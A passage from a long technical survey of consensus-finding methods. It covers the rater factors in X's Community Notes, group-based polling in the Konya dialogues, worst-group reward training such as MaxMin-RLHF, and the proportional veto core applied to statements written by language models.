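The problem also appears outside Community Notes. *Refactor Analysis* (2026), a paper on counting factors in many kinds of data, found no significant relationship between traditional correlation-based measures of whether data have a single dimension and a measure based on predicting hidden data. Its test hides whole blocks of a table, which here would mean all the ratings that some people gave to some notes. This is harder than the test above, which hid scattered single ratings and so kept every rater and every note in the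 data used for fitting.

### COVID and Ukraine notes left out of the fit

A second factor could improve prediction without representing a viewpoint, because it might only reflect what a note is about or how contested it is. To test this, Andreou and Sirivianos removed all notes on COVID and vaccines and on Ukraine and Russia, the two subjects furthest out on the second axis. They estimated each rater's position from 45.9 million ratings on eight other subjects and then held those positions fixed. For each removed subject, they used half of the ratings to estimate the notes' positions and predicted the other half.

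| Subject left out | Error with no factors | With the first axis | With both axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

On both subjects, the second axis helped more than the first. Shuffling the second-axis positions among raters removed the benefit and slightly increased the error. People's ratings on subjects such as climate, guns and cryptocurrency therefore help predict which of them will like a particular vaccine note. A factor that recorded only the subject or how contentious it is could not do that.

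Andreou and Sirivianos say they have shown that a second rater dimension carries over between subjects, but not which dimension it is. The second axis in this fit has a correlation of only 0.26 with the second axis in the main fit, and an equally strong negative correlation with the first, so the test does not show that the two second axes are the same.

### What the second axis might mean

Andreou and Sirivianos call the second axis trust in institutions, a label they chose by looking at where notes on different subjects fall. Notes on immigration, elections and guns differ almost entirely along the first axis, while notes on Ukraine and on Israel and Gaza differ about equally along both. The most extreme average positions on the second axis belong to notes on COVID and Ukraine, where people argue over whether to believe official sources. The average for immigration is near zero.

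The second axis could plausibly reflect trust in institutions, but nobody asked the raters whether they trust institutions, and the topics come from English keywords that matched only 21 per cent of notes. The axis may also partly reflect other things. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, how lenient they are in general and how extreme their position is on the first axis together explain 9.6 per cent of the variation on the second. X's groupings of people by region, country or language explain 7.1 per cent. Those shares are small, but that doesn't mean trust explains the rest.

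Raters are also distributed differently along the two axes. Among people who have submitted at least 50 ratings, the distribution along the first axis has two peaks, one for each political camp. Along the second, raters are spread continuously with no gap, however active they are, so clustering software would find no natural place to divide them.

### One axis, different sides in different countries

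X developed the model in the United States. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) used 133 million ratings up to March 2025 to examine what the model's single factor measures in 13 countries.

X does not reveal which accounts belong to its Community Notes contributors, so the researchers could not compare raters' positions with raters' politics. Instead, they estimated the politics of each post's author from the members of parliament the author follows. They used an expert survey of parties to place authors on two scales, one from left to right and one for hostility to elites. They then tested how well each scale predicts whether the notes on an author's posts fall above or below zero.

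Each figure below is the probability that the political scale puts two authors in the right order, when one author's notes fall mostly on one side of the axis and the other's fall mostly on the other side. A figure of 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Main divide" is the direction that best explains which politicians people in that country follow.

| Country | Left–right | Hostility to elites | Main divide |
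|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| France | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Argentina | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Israel | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Brazil | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

The main divide averages 0.81 across all 13 countries, so the factor follows whatever mostly divides politics in each country. In France that is left against right, and in Argentina it is closer to critics of the elite against everyone else. In Brazil neither scale matches the factor as well as the main divide does, so the factor seems to track something that the survey's two scales don't measure. The two scales are indistinguishable for the United States, perhaps because the survey had only two main parties to calibrate them with.

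A rule based on agreement across a single axis can thus require different people to agree in Buenos Aires and in Paris, even with the same settings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti see the close match with national politics as support for X's design. Andreou and Sirivianos see the link with hostility to elites as what one would expect if a single factor were combining two disagreements. Both readings fit the table, because a factor can capture the main divide in every country and still miss the second one.

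### Sides that move with the raters

Even a model with the right number of axes estimates everyone's positions together, so a person's position can change because other people have joined or changed how they rate.

In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) refitted X's model week by week around September 2022, when X began to make the right to write notes depend on how often a contributor's ratings matched the final outcome. The smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent. Some of its members moved towards the centre, and others crossed to the other side. X's current checks require "helpful" ratings from both sides of zero, so a rater who crosses counts towards the other side's minimum.

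Alimohammadi and colleagues think that members of the minority conformed to protect their standing. They support this with the finding that people who had been rating before the change moved further than newcomers did. But the evidence is observational, and X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. The model's error in predicting the following week's ratings also rose by 76 per cent. Strategic rating could cause that, but so could new raters or new topics on which disagreements don't fit a single axis well.

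The most active raters strongly influence where the axis lies. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, the most active 1 per cent of raters cast 23.1 per cent of all ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran X's published algorithm with different pools of raters and found that a few dozen very active people often determine whether a note appears.

Chuai and colleagues reran the scoring without the ratings added after X displayed a note by people whose records differed from the note writer's. Helpfulness scores rose most for notes that X had stopped displaying, although these people had cast only 7.9 per cent of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised rating than because of poor quality. The rerun is better evidence that polarised rating matters than that poor quality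 matters less, because removing a note's likeliest critics will usually raise its score whether or not they were right.

### Which notes stay hidden

Notes that left and right rate differently seldom appear, as the designers intended. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 6.9 per cent of notes about the election reached helpful status during the 2024 US presidential campaign, compared with 14.7 per cent of all notes in the same period. Election notes also reached that status less often than notes overall around elections in Britain, France and Germany. Notes about scams and impersonation reached it 39 per cent of the time. An accurate note about a candidate can fail just because one side won't rate it helpful.

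To isolate the second axis, Andreou and Sirivianos took the 20% of notes that least divided left from right. They sorted these into five equal groups by how strongly they divided raters on the second axis, then checked which notes X had published. Notes that divide people on the second axis also attract fewer ratings, which lowers their chances of being published, so they repeated the comparison with several different minimums for the number of ratings.

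| Minimum ratings per note | Published, least divided on the second axis | Published, most divided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 63.1% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 71.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 71.5% | 11.7% |

Among notes with at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5 per cent of those that barely divided raters on either axis. It published only 11.7 per cent of those that barely divided left from right but strongly divided raters on the second axis.

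Andreou and Sirivianos show that the missing factor does not cause this gap. They compared the note intercepts, the scores X uses to decide publication, in fits with one factor and with two. From the least to the most divided group, the average intercept falls from 0.793 to 0.581 with one factor and from 0.801 to 0.563 with two. These numbers are on a different scale from X's threshold of 0.40. If X added a second factor and kept its present rule, these notes would stay hidden.

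Part of the fall is arithmetic. If two camps of equal size give a note 95 per cent approval overall, their approval rates can differ by at most ten points, 100 against 90. A note that divides people sharply must therefore have a lower average, whether or not the model accounts for the division. The real averages look like the earlier trust example with camps of equal size, where adding the axis leaves the baseline unchanged. Some individual notes could still do well only because one camp is larger, and the averages would not show this.

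The second factor adds an explanation for the low score. A model with two factors can distinguish a note that people at one end of the second axis strongly support from one that is mildly unpopular, while a model with one factor can't. Some of the notes with one-sided support may also be less helpful on their merits, as Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge.

### Whose agreement to require

Better prediction isn't enough to determine how to use that information. A factor for humour might also predict ratings well, but X's designers did not want to bridge it. Goyal and colleagues list four properties that a system like Community Notes should have, including accurate estimates of note quality from few ratings and resistance to manipulation. They check their model by how well it predicts ratings, but they don't include prediction among the four properties.

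The opposite mistake is to ignore a disagreement because it hardly affects prediction. The third factor's improvement of 0.0008 is about what one would get by correcting completely wrong predictions for one rating in 2,000. Those ratings could all come from a small group, such as a religious minority that objects to a particular kind of note, if the group cast one rating in 200 and the model mispredicted a tenth of them. The group's disagreement would barely change an average over millions of ratings, but whether to consult the group would depend on other things.

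Andreou and Sirivianos point out that if X decided the second axis matters, it could change its rule in two ways. Requiring agreement on both axes would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting agreement on either would be looser. The invented example below shows this with groups and a 60 per cent threshold. In it, 60 per cent of raters trust institutions and 40 per cent do not, and each camp is half left-wing and half right-wing.

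| Note | Left; right | Trusting; distrustful | Left–right only | Both axes | Either axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a vaccine | 63%; 63% | 95%; 15% | passes | fails | passes |
| On a candidate | 96%; 30% | 63%; 63% | fails | fails | passes |
| On a scam | 80%; 80% | 80%; 80% | passes | passes | passes |

If a note needs agreement across both axes, people who distrust health agencies can keep the vaccine note off a post even though left and right support it equally. That may leave a harmful post without an accurate note, but the distrustful readers are also the people who most need to see the note, and one that 85 per cent of them reject may not persuade many. If agreement across either axis is enough, X would publish the vaccine note, but also the note on the candidate, which only one political side likes. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X now publishes 0.45 per cent of notes that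 divide raters on the political axis but not on the second one, and the looser rule could let many of these through.

It would not necessarily get the notes that started the argument published. If only half of the raters trusted institutions, approval of the vaccine note would drop to 55 per cent on both political sides. Left and right would still rate it alike, but with approval that low it would fail under all three rules. To publish such a note, X would have to treat strong support from one end of the second axis as enough.

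"Agreement on both axes" is also ambiguous, because it could mean approval from each side of each axis or from every combination of politics and trust. Suppose the four combinations are equally large, and a note is approved by 100 per cent of the trusting left and the distrustful right, but by only 40 per cent of the trusting right and the distrustful left. Each side of each axis then approves at 70 per cent, so the note passes, although most raters in two of the four combinations reject it. A model with two factors would not detect this split, because approval does not rise or fall along either axis.

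The ratings do not determine where the two axes lie. Rotating both together leaves every prediction unchanged, so Andreou and Sirivianos had to choose a convention, and they made the first axis the direction in which notes vary most. Suppose X applied its present limit of 0.5 on a note's factor to each axis separately. A note at 0 on the first axis and 0.6 on the second would fail. After a 45-degree rotation of the axes, the same note would be at about 0.42 on both and would pass. Designers who want agreement between people who trust institutions and people who don't would therefore have to define trust and find out who has it, for instance by asking.

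## Projects that name or count the groups before choosing statements and AI responses

Organisers who ask people which group they belong to don't have to interpret a learned axis, but they must decide beforehand which divisions matter. Developers who train a language model for several groups of annotators make a similar decision when they name the groups or choose how many to look for.

### Three sides in the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues

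Between April and July 2024, Konya and colleagues ran four rounds of dialogue with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society peacebuilders. The team treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third group, separate from Israelis and Palestinians, because its members might not fully identify with either. About 100 peacebuilders took part in three separate rounds, one for each group, and about 120 took part in a final joint round.

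The separate rounds were a way to build trust. Participants listed actions they would not accept from the other side and actions they would not take themselves. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews said they themselves would not talk of deporting Palestinians.

In every round, participants answered open questions and voted on each other's answers. The team kept answers that did well on either max-min agreement or the Community Notes method. A language model condensed these answers into a few statements, which local language experts checked. Participants then voted on the final wording, and none of these votes were predicted.

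The team published ten joint statements. The five addressed to world leaders had max-min agreement of 90 to 94 per cent, including 92 per cent for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. For the five addressed to residents of the region, it ranged from 84 per cent, for demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion, to 96 per cent, for recognising both peoples' right to self-determination.

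All ten would have done at least as well with two groups instead of three, because merging Palestinian citizens of Israel with either of the other groups cannot lower max-min agreement.

Finer divisions mattered less. In the final vote, people from Gaza and the West Bank were not counted separately, and neither were religious and secular Israeli Jews. An answer also did not have to pass within each age, gender or religiosity group to reach that vote.

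How much this matters depends on how many people on a side agree with the statement. If 92 per cent of a side agree, then at least 60 per cent of any fifth of that side also agree. If 84 per cent agree, the share in a given fifth could be as low as 20 per cent. With 120 people divided equally among three sides, a fifth of a side is only eight people.

Nobody outside the project can check other groupings, because the team withheld figures for each side to prevent malicious use. It also published only selected results, so readers can't tell how many proposals failed. The participants were self-selected peacebuilders, and the team warns against reading the results as the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general.

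### Nineteen overlapping segments

In 2023, Konya and colleagues used many more groups when writing policies on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and vaccines. About 1,000 Americans voted on each finished policy. The team reported support in 19 segments based on six attributes. For each attribute, the table gives the lowest support among its segments.

| Grouping | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccines |
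|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Age (5 segments) | 72% | 78% | 73% |
| Gender (2) | 70% | 79% | 75% |
| Religion (3) | 70% | 75% | 76% |
| Race (3) | 70% | 79% | 74% |
| Education (3) | 70% | 79% | 76% |
| Political party (3) | 72% | 77% | 72% |

All three policies pass a 70 per cent threshold under every grouping. At 75 per cent, the vaccine policy passes when people are grouped by gender, religion or education, but fails when they are grouped by age, race or party. These differences may be due to chance, since an estimate from 100 people has a margin of error of about nine points.

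A vote on a whole policy can also hide disagreement over its parts. Only 64 per cent of all participants supported the clause on what to say when evidence about vaccines conflicts. Whichever of the six attributes is used to divide participants into segments, support in at least one segment must have been 64 per cent or lower, so the clause would have failed a 70 per cent threshold that the full policy passed.

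The 19 segments overlap, unlike the groups in a partition. A 60-year-old white Christian woman who votes Republican and has a master's degree belongs to six of them. Each attribute alone divides everyone into separate groups, so the segments form six partitions of the same people. A policy that passes in all 19 segments is jointly acceptable under each partition.

A policy that passes in every overlapping segment can still fail in a group that combines attributes. The segments include women and Republicans, but not Republican women. If half of the Republicans were women, the 72 per cent support among Republicans for the vaccine policy could come from 100 per cent support among the men and 44 per cent among the women. Combining all six attributes would protect every such group, but it would produce 810 groups for about 1,000 voters.

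The team drew the segments so that each had at least 100 people. This reduced noise but also limited which groups could have their own segment. All religious non-Christians share one segment, and everyone who is neither white nor Black is in another called "Other".

### Training a model for the worst-off group

Standard training on human preferences fits one *reward model*, which predicts how much people will like a response, to everyone's choices. It then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead fit a reward model to each group and train the language model, or *policy*, for whichever group is worst off. They look for the policy *π* that achieves

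max over *π* of { min over *u* of E[*r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*)] − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀) }.

Here *r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*) is the reward that group *u* gets from response *y* to prompt *x*, and E is the average over prompts and over the policy's responses. KL measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model *π*₀, and *β* sets the penalty for moving. At each step, the training program finds the group with the lowest score and adjusts the policy to raise that group's score.

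If the annotators' groups are unknown, the developers choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each. The software assigns each annotator to the model that gives the highest probability to that person's choices taken together. It then refits each model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it and repeats both steps.

Suppose one reward model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, while another gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying each set gives 0.336 and 0.270, so the annotator is assigned entirely to the first group even though the second fits almost as well. As in k-means, whoever runs the software chooses the number of groups.

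In the larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators from two groups with different preferences. The developers set the software to look for two groups, and after four rounds it had sorted every annotator correctly. Because they gave it the true number of groups, the experiment does not show how well it would sort annotators if given the wrong number.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared the trained policy with the starting model on 50 prompts. On one of three datasets, the policy won 57.5 per cent of comparisons by one group's standards and 60 per cent by the other's. A policy trained with a single reward model on equal numbers from both groups won 56 and 52 per cent respectively. The lower of the two win rates was therefore 5.5 points higher with the first policy. On the other two datasets, it was only about one and three points higher, which could easily be chance with so few prompts.

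### A low minimum instead of a refusal

Training with this objective always produces a policy, however far apart the groups are, whereas a threshold rule can find that no statement is acceptable to every group. If nothing is acceptable to every group, the only sign in training is a low minimum reward, and even that may not appear. Developers have to notice it and decide whether it is too low.

Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the process in their 2023 policy project does not directly handle cases where no consensus exists but someone must still make a decision. They suggest that organisers could then rank proposals by simple approval across the population.

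A policy can also give every group an acceptable average reward when every possible response is unacceptable to some group. In the earlier example, the four statements can serve as the possible responses and the four blocs' approval rates as the rewards. No statement has more than 40 per cent approval in every bloc. But a policy that gives S1 and S3 half the time each averages 65 per cent approval in P, 60 in Q, 80 in R and 70 in T. Every bloc reaches the 60 per cent threshold on average, although P rejects S3 and Q rejects S1.

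The objective also averages over prompts, so good responses on some subjects can make up for bad ones on others. To learn whether a response is acceptable to every group, developers have to check it in each one.

If a group's reward is the average of its parts' rewards, splitting the group cannot raise the lowest group reward for a fixed policy. Separately fitted reward models may not meet this condition. They also have no natural common scale, because they predict choices only from differences between rewards. Adding 1 to all of one group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off. The lowest group reward is meaningful only if the developers first put the groups' rewards on a comparable scale.

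*Projection Optimization* (2025) comes closer to a threshold rule. It gives each group a target set of acceptable average rewards and defines "consensus" as getting as close as possible to the intersection of all the sets. Any distance that remains after training measures how far the policy falls short. This definition requires the sets to overlap, because the distance to an empty intersection is undefined.

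### Small groups and overlapping groups of annotators

Naming a small group does not protect it if the developers have too little data to learn what it wants. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested this in *SharedRep-RLHF* with two known groups whose preferences they simulated. In a film-review task, the majority wanted short texts and the minority wanted short, positive ones. In a maths task, the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations.

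The table compares the minority's average score under two methods. MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model separately. The other method uses all the data to learn traits common to both groups, then learns how much each group values them.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: separate models | Reviews: shared traits | Maths: separate models | Maths: shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
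| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true preferences scored 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the maths. With separate models, the minority's score on the reviews fell steadily as its share shrank. Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small, but on the maths it did worse than separate models once the minority reached 15 per cent. Asking for too many groups would also leave less data for each, so it is likely to cause the same problem, although this experiment always used two groups.

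Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, trained small language models to match how different groups answer survey questions. They tried three ways of combining the groups' rewards: averaging them, using only the lowest, and giving more weight to groups that had done badly so far. When the groups were countries and the models predicted the spread of answers, the third method gave the highest minimum country score for all three models tested. For Gemma-2-2B, that minimum was 0.843, against an average of 0.861. Using only the lowest reward produced a lower minimum, perhaps because it discards useful information in the other groups' rewards.

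These scores measure how closely a model's predicted answers match a group's, so they are not approval rates. In a second test, the groups were American demographic categories such as Protestants, conservatives, men and Republicans, and one person can belong to all four. With plain averaging, adding another category with mostly the same members gives those people more influence. Listing the same group twice does not change the minimum score, but adding a category whose members hold different opinions can lower it.

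*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that lets the policy give users different responses depending on which of several overlapping groups they belong to. Ten such groups can produce 1,024 combinations of memberships, too many to learn separately, so the method learns one policy for all of them. It bounds how far the average satisfaction of each named group's members can fall below what the best fixed mix of responses for that group would give, and the bound holds for every named group at once.

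The amount of data the method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. Adding more large groups therefore requires little extra data, while halving the smallest group roughly doubles the number of people required. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the best fixed mix for the worst-served group would have satisfied its members 8 per cent more than the policy did. The gap was 28 per cent for another method, which serves everyone the same mix.

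With personalised responses, groups don't have to accept the same answer. This can work for a chatbot giving private advice, but a public fact-checking note or a joint demand to world leaders must have one text for everyone.

### What annotators' choices can reveal

Developers can learn about a disagreement only if annotators see responses that differ on it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had selected three of the four to differ in values, for example one traditional, one secular and one balanced.

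In every country, people's scores formed a single peak near the balanced position, but many people clearly leaned one way or the other. Treating each country as one group would therefore hide large differences within it, and clustering would have no obvious gap at which to divide people. The value scales correlate with common political divides, so differences in scores may partly reflect political orientation, but the scales do not replace asking annotators about their politics.

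When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. If annotators can choose only among such responses, religious and secular annotators may make similar choices, and software that groups annotators by their choices will then put them together.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by asking a model to write a set of four responses together that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15 to 60 per cent. They used this approach to collect the Community Alignment dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the five countries.

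The dataset can show which responses different people prefer, but not whether they would accept the others. A person's choice is recorded the same way whether all four responses were good or all four were poor. To find responses that they would all accept, researchers would also need to ask people whether each one is good enough.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that comparisons can also leave groups hidden. If each annotator makes one comparison and half choose each response, there may be two opposed groups or a single group of people who don't care. Asking each annotator for more comparisons helps, and letting them say that two responses are equally good would distinguish these cases more directly.

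### Who has changed the grouping

The two Konya projects and most of the training studies take their groups as given, though the 2023 project reports the same votes under six different ways of grouping the voters.

| Study | Groups | What it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Konya and colleagues, 2025 | three, named | nothing about the groups |
| Konya and colleagues, 2023 | 19 overlapping segments, named | which attribute divides the voters |
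| Chakraborty and colleagues | two, inferred from choices | the groups' relative sizes, for the single reward model |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | two, known | the minority's share |
| Srewa and colleagues | countries or demographic categories | how to combine rewards |
| Brodkey and colleagues | overlapping, named | the training method and the amount of data |

A few other studies vary the number of groups. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) examines how well competing AI providers' models cover demographic groups. With more groups, a combination of models fitted the data better, but the theoretical guarantee for the worst-covered group weakened. The guarantee is not an approval rate, so the result does not show how many responses every group would still accept.

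*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) clustered people who had labelled texts as sexist or not, trying every number of clusters from 2 to 20. By the silhouette coefficient, a common statistical criterion, the best number was three for English and two for Spanish. But one of the two Spanish clusters included both annotators who called 7 per cent of texts sexist and annotators who called 89 per cent sexist. The paper argues for three clusters in Spanish as well, because they separate these annotators better.

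The two extreme groupings also appear in work on training data. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared several ways to handle disagreement between raters. Averaging all ratings, which treats the raters as one group, reduced the trained model's toxicity score by 0.229. Keeping only unanimous ratings, which in effect makes each rater a group of one, reduced it by 0.039. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since requiring unanimity discards every example on which raters disagree.

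Developers could test the number of groups directly by training five policies, one for each number from one to five. They should then compare all five on the same set of groups, using people whose choices were not used in training. If they instead compared each policy's minimum over its own training groups, the five-group policy could look worse than the two-group policy simply because its minimum covers more groups.

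## Selection rules that fix no groups in advance

Some selection rules don't need a value of *K* because they protect every large enough set of people who agree, even if no one has identified them as a group. The proportional veto core does this when selecting a single option, by letting large enough coalitions block options they dislike. Justified representation does it when selecting a list of statements, by reserving places for large like-minded groups.

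### A veto that grows with the coalition

The economist Hervé Moulin introduced the *proportional veto core* in 1981. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) summarizes its principle as giving any share of the voters the power to veto the same share of the options. Ianovski and Kondratev, in *Computing the Proportional Veto Core*, recommend vetoes when the main aim is to avoid an option that is very bad for particular people or groups, rather than to please as many people as possible.

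Each of *n* people ranks all *m* options. A coalition *T* blocks an option if every member prefers all the options in some set *S* to it, and

|*S*| ÷ *m* > 1 − |*T*| ÷ *n*,

where the bars mean the number of members. The core consists of the options that no coalition blocks. With 100 people and four options, the rule works out as follows.

| Size of coalition | What its members must all prefer to the option they block |
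|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | they cannot block anything |
| 26 to 50 | the other three options |
| 51 to 75 | the same two options |
| 76 to 100 | the same one option |

A bloc of 30 can block an option only if all its members prefer more than 70 per cent of the options to it. If they all rank an option last, they prefer the other three, which make up 75 per cent of the options, so they can block it. A bloc of 20 would need more than 80 per cent, so it can't block any option. Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option and never contains one that more than *n* ÷ *m* people rank last, as *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) recounts.

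The 40 objectors spread evenly over two groups of 50 could not block any option under a 60 per cent threshold, but here they can block one if they all rank it last out of four.

To apply the rule to the four blocs from the earlier example, suppose everyone in a bloc ranks the statements by the bloc's approval rates, with ties broken as shown.

| Bloc | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| P (30 people) | S1, S4, S2, S3 |
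| Q (20) | S3, S4, S2, S1 |
| R (30) | S2, S1, S3, S4 |
| T (20) | S3, S1, S4, S2 |

P blocks S3 and R blocks S4. Q and T are too small to block their last choices, so S1 and S2 survive. S2 only just survives, because all 50 people in P and T prefer both S1 and S4 to it, and one more person with those preferences would be enough to block it. Redrawing the borders between the blocs doesn't change the result, because the rule depends only on individual people's rankings.

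The outcome is very different from the one based on approval rates. S3 has the most support overall and the highest minimum approval across the four blocs, but it is eliminated. S2 survives although only 20 per cent of T approve of it. An option can therefore survive the vetoes without being acceptable to everyone. If there are only two options, and 50 people want one and 50 want the other, both survive, and the rule has no result that would indicate a lack of consensus.

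### Approvals are not rankings

Polis and Community Notes ask people whether they accept an item, not how they rank it against others. One could turn approvals into rankings by putting each person's approved options first and breaking ties arbitrarily, but Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025) show in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* that this can leave only an option nobody approves of. Suppose three people vote on options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first approves of *b* and *c*, the second of *b* and *d*, and the third of *c* and *d*. If the tie-breaking puts *d* last for the first person, *c* last for the second and *b* last for the third, and each person blocks their last-ranked option, only *a* remains.

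Halpern and colleagues instead designed a rule that uses approvals. It guarantees that at least one member of a group approves of the winner if every member approves of at least a share *s* of the options and the group makes up more than 1 − *s* of the voters. If each member approves of 60 per cent of the options, the guarantee covers any group above 40 per cent of the voters, whereas choosing the option with the most approvals protects such groups only above 62.5 per cent. The new rule favours flexible voters and does little for a minority that dislikes most of the options. A group whose members approve of only a tenth of the options is covered only if it makes up more than 90 per cent of the voters.

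### A tolerance for endless lists

A language model can write a practically unlimited number of statements, so nobody can count the share of options that a coalition prefers. Chooi and colleagues replace the count with a probability. They take some source of statements, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, and write *μ*(*S*) for the probability that a statement drawn from it belongs to the set *S*. A coalition *T* blocks a statement if all its members prefer everything in *S* to it and

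*μ*(*S*) > 1 − |*T*| ÷ *n* + *ε*.

The tolerance *ε* makes blocking harder. With *ε* = 0.1, a coalition of 30 in 100 voters must prefer more than 80 per cent of the alternatives to a statement in order to block it, up from 70. A statement's *critical ε* is the smallest *ε* at which no coalition can block it. One can read it as the share of all voters that would have to be subtracted from every coalition before none could block the statement, so a lower value is better.

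For any positive *ε*, the surviving statements together have a probability of at least *ε*, which means that some always exist. To see why, let the *n* people take turns to strike out the statements they like least among those left. Each strikes out a share of (1 − *ε*) ÷ *n*, so a share *ε* remains at the end. (If a statement is too large for one turn, a person uses up only part of it.)

Suppose *ε* is 0.1 and a bloc of 30 people in 100 could block a statement that survives to the end. The bloc must then prefer a set *S*, which has more than 80 per cent of the probability, to that statement. Because the statement was available throughout, the bloc's members struck out only things they liked no better, and none of those are in *S*. Each member struck out 0.9 per cent, so together they removed 27 per cent, but less than 20 per cent lies outside *S*. Therefore no such bloc exists, and the same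 argument works for coalitions of other sizes.

Without the tolerance, voters may be able to block every statement on an infinite list. For example, if everyone prefers each statement to the one before it, all the voters together can block any statement in favor of the next.

Chooi and colleagues adapt the striking-out procedure for large populations. An organiser draws a sample of statements, then repeatedly picks a person at random and removes that person's least favourite, until one statement is left. The sample size depends on *ε* but not on the number of voters. For *ε* = 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, 60 random statements are enough to include a survivor. Identifying one requires about 48,000 statements under their formula and almost as many answers, and many of those answers come from people choosing among tens of thousands of statements. They prove that in the worst case no method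 can avoid the steep growth in sample size as *ε* shrinks.

### Tests on simulated voters

Much smaller samples worked in their experiments, which used simulated voters. For each of six political topics, they drew 100 personas from a published collection loosely modelled on the US census. The language model gpt-5-mini wrote a statement for each persona and then ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. Each voting rule chose one statement from a sample of 20, using the rankings of only 20 voters. The table gives the average critical *ε* of each rule's choices, measured against all 100 voters and statements.

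| Rule | Abortion | Policing | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that picks from the veto core | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.0075 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze (based on head-to-head majorities) | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.0203 | 0.0133 | 0.0063 |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | 0.0268 | 0.0158 |
| A random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0103 | 0.0082 |

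A rule built to pick from the core predictably scores best on a measure of closeness to the core, so the more useful result is that 20 voters and 20 statements were enough. On all six topics, choosing the statement with the most first choices did worse than choosing at random. The Schulze figures matter because the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements from people's opinions, uses the Schulze rule. The four standard rules came out in the same order on real ranked votes from a public library of elections.

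Chooi and colleagues also asked a GPT model to write a common-ground statement itself. Given only the topic, the model wrote statements on abortion with an average critical *ε* of 0.0103 for the mixed population, about as good as Schulze's choices. When all the voters were conservative personas, the figure rose to 0.2775, worse than the 0.1751 of a random statement. Giving the model descriptions of 20 voters lowered it to 0.1065, while the rule based on the veto core scored 0.0013. The model's statements seem to have reflected a general middle ground that did not fit the conservative electorate. These results do not show that real people would accept the chosen statements.

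### Which alternatives count

The veto core removes one decision about groups, but its result depends on the list of alternatives. A bloc of 20 in 100 can block nothing when there are four alternatives, but when there are six it can block the one it ranks last, because the other five make up more than 80 per cent of the list.

Chooi and colleagues use the example of a language model that usually writes neutral summaries but occasionally insults a minority. Suppose the minority is 10 per cent of the voters and the list has 99 neutral statements and one insult. The minority prefers 99 per cent of the list to the insult and needs only 90, so it can block the insult. If the list instead has 80 neutral statements and 20 insults, the minority can block at most the nine insults it ranks lowest, and only if its members agree on which nine those are. Anyone who can add many similar statements to the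 list can therefore weaken a minority's veto, much as they can shift the map in Polis.

Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of statements must itself be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a neutral language model, or one that writes from the standpoint of randomly drawn voters. Under the second option, a group's share of the statements follows its share of the population.

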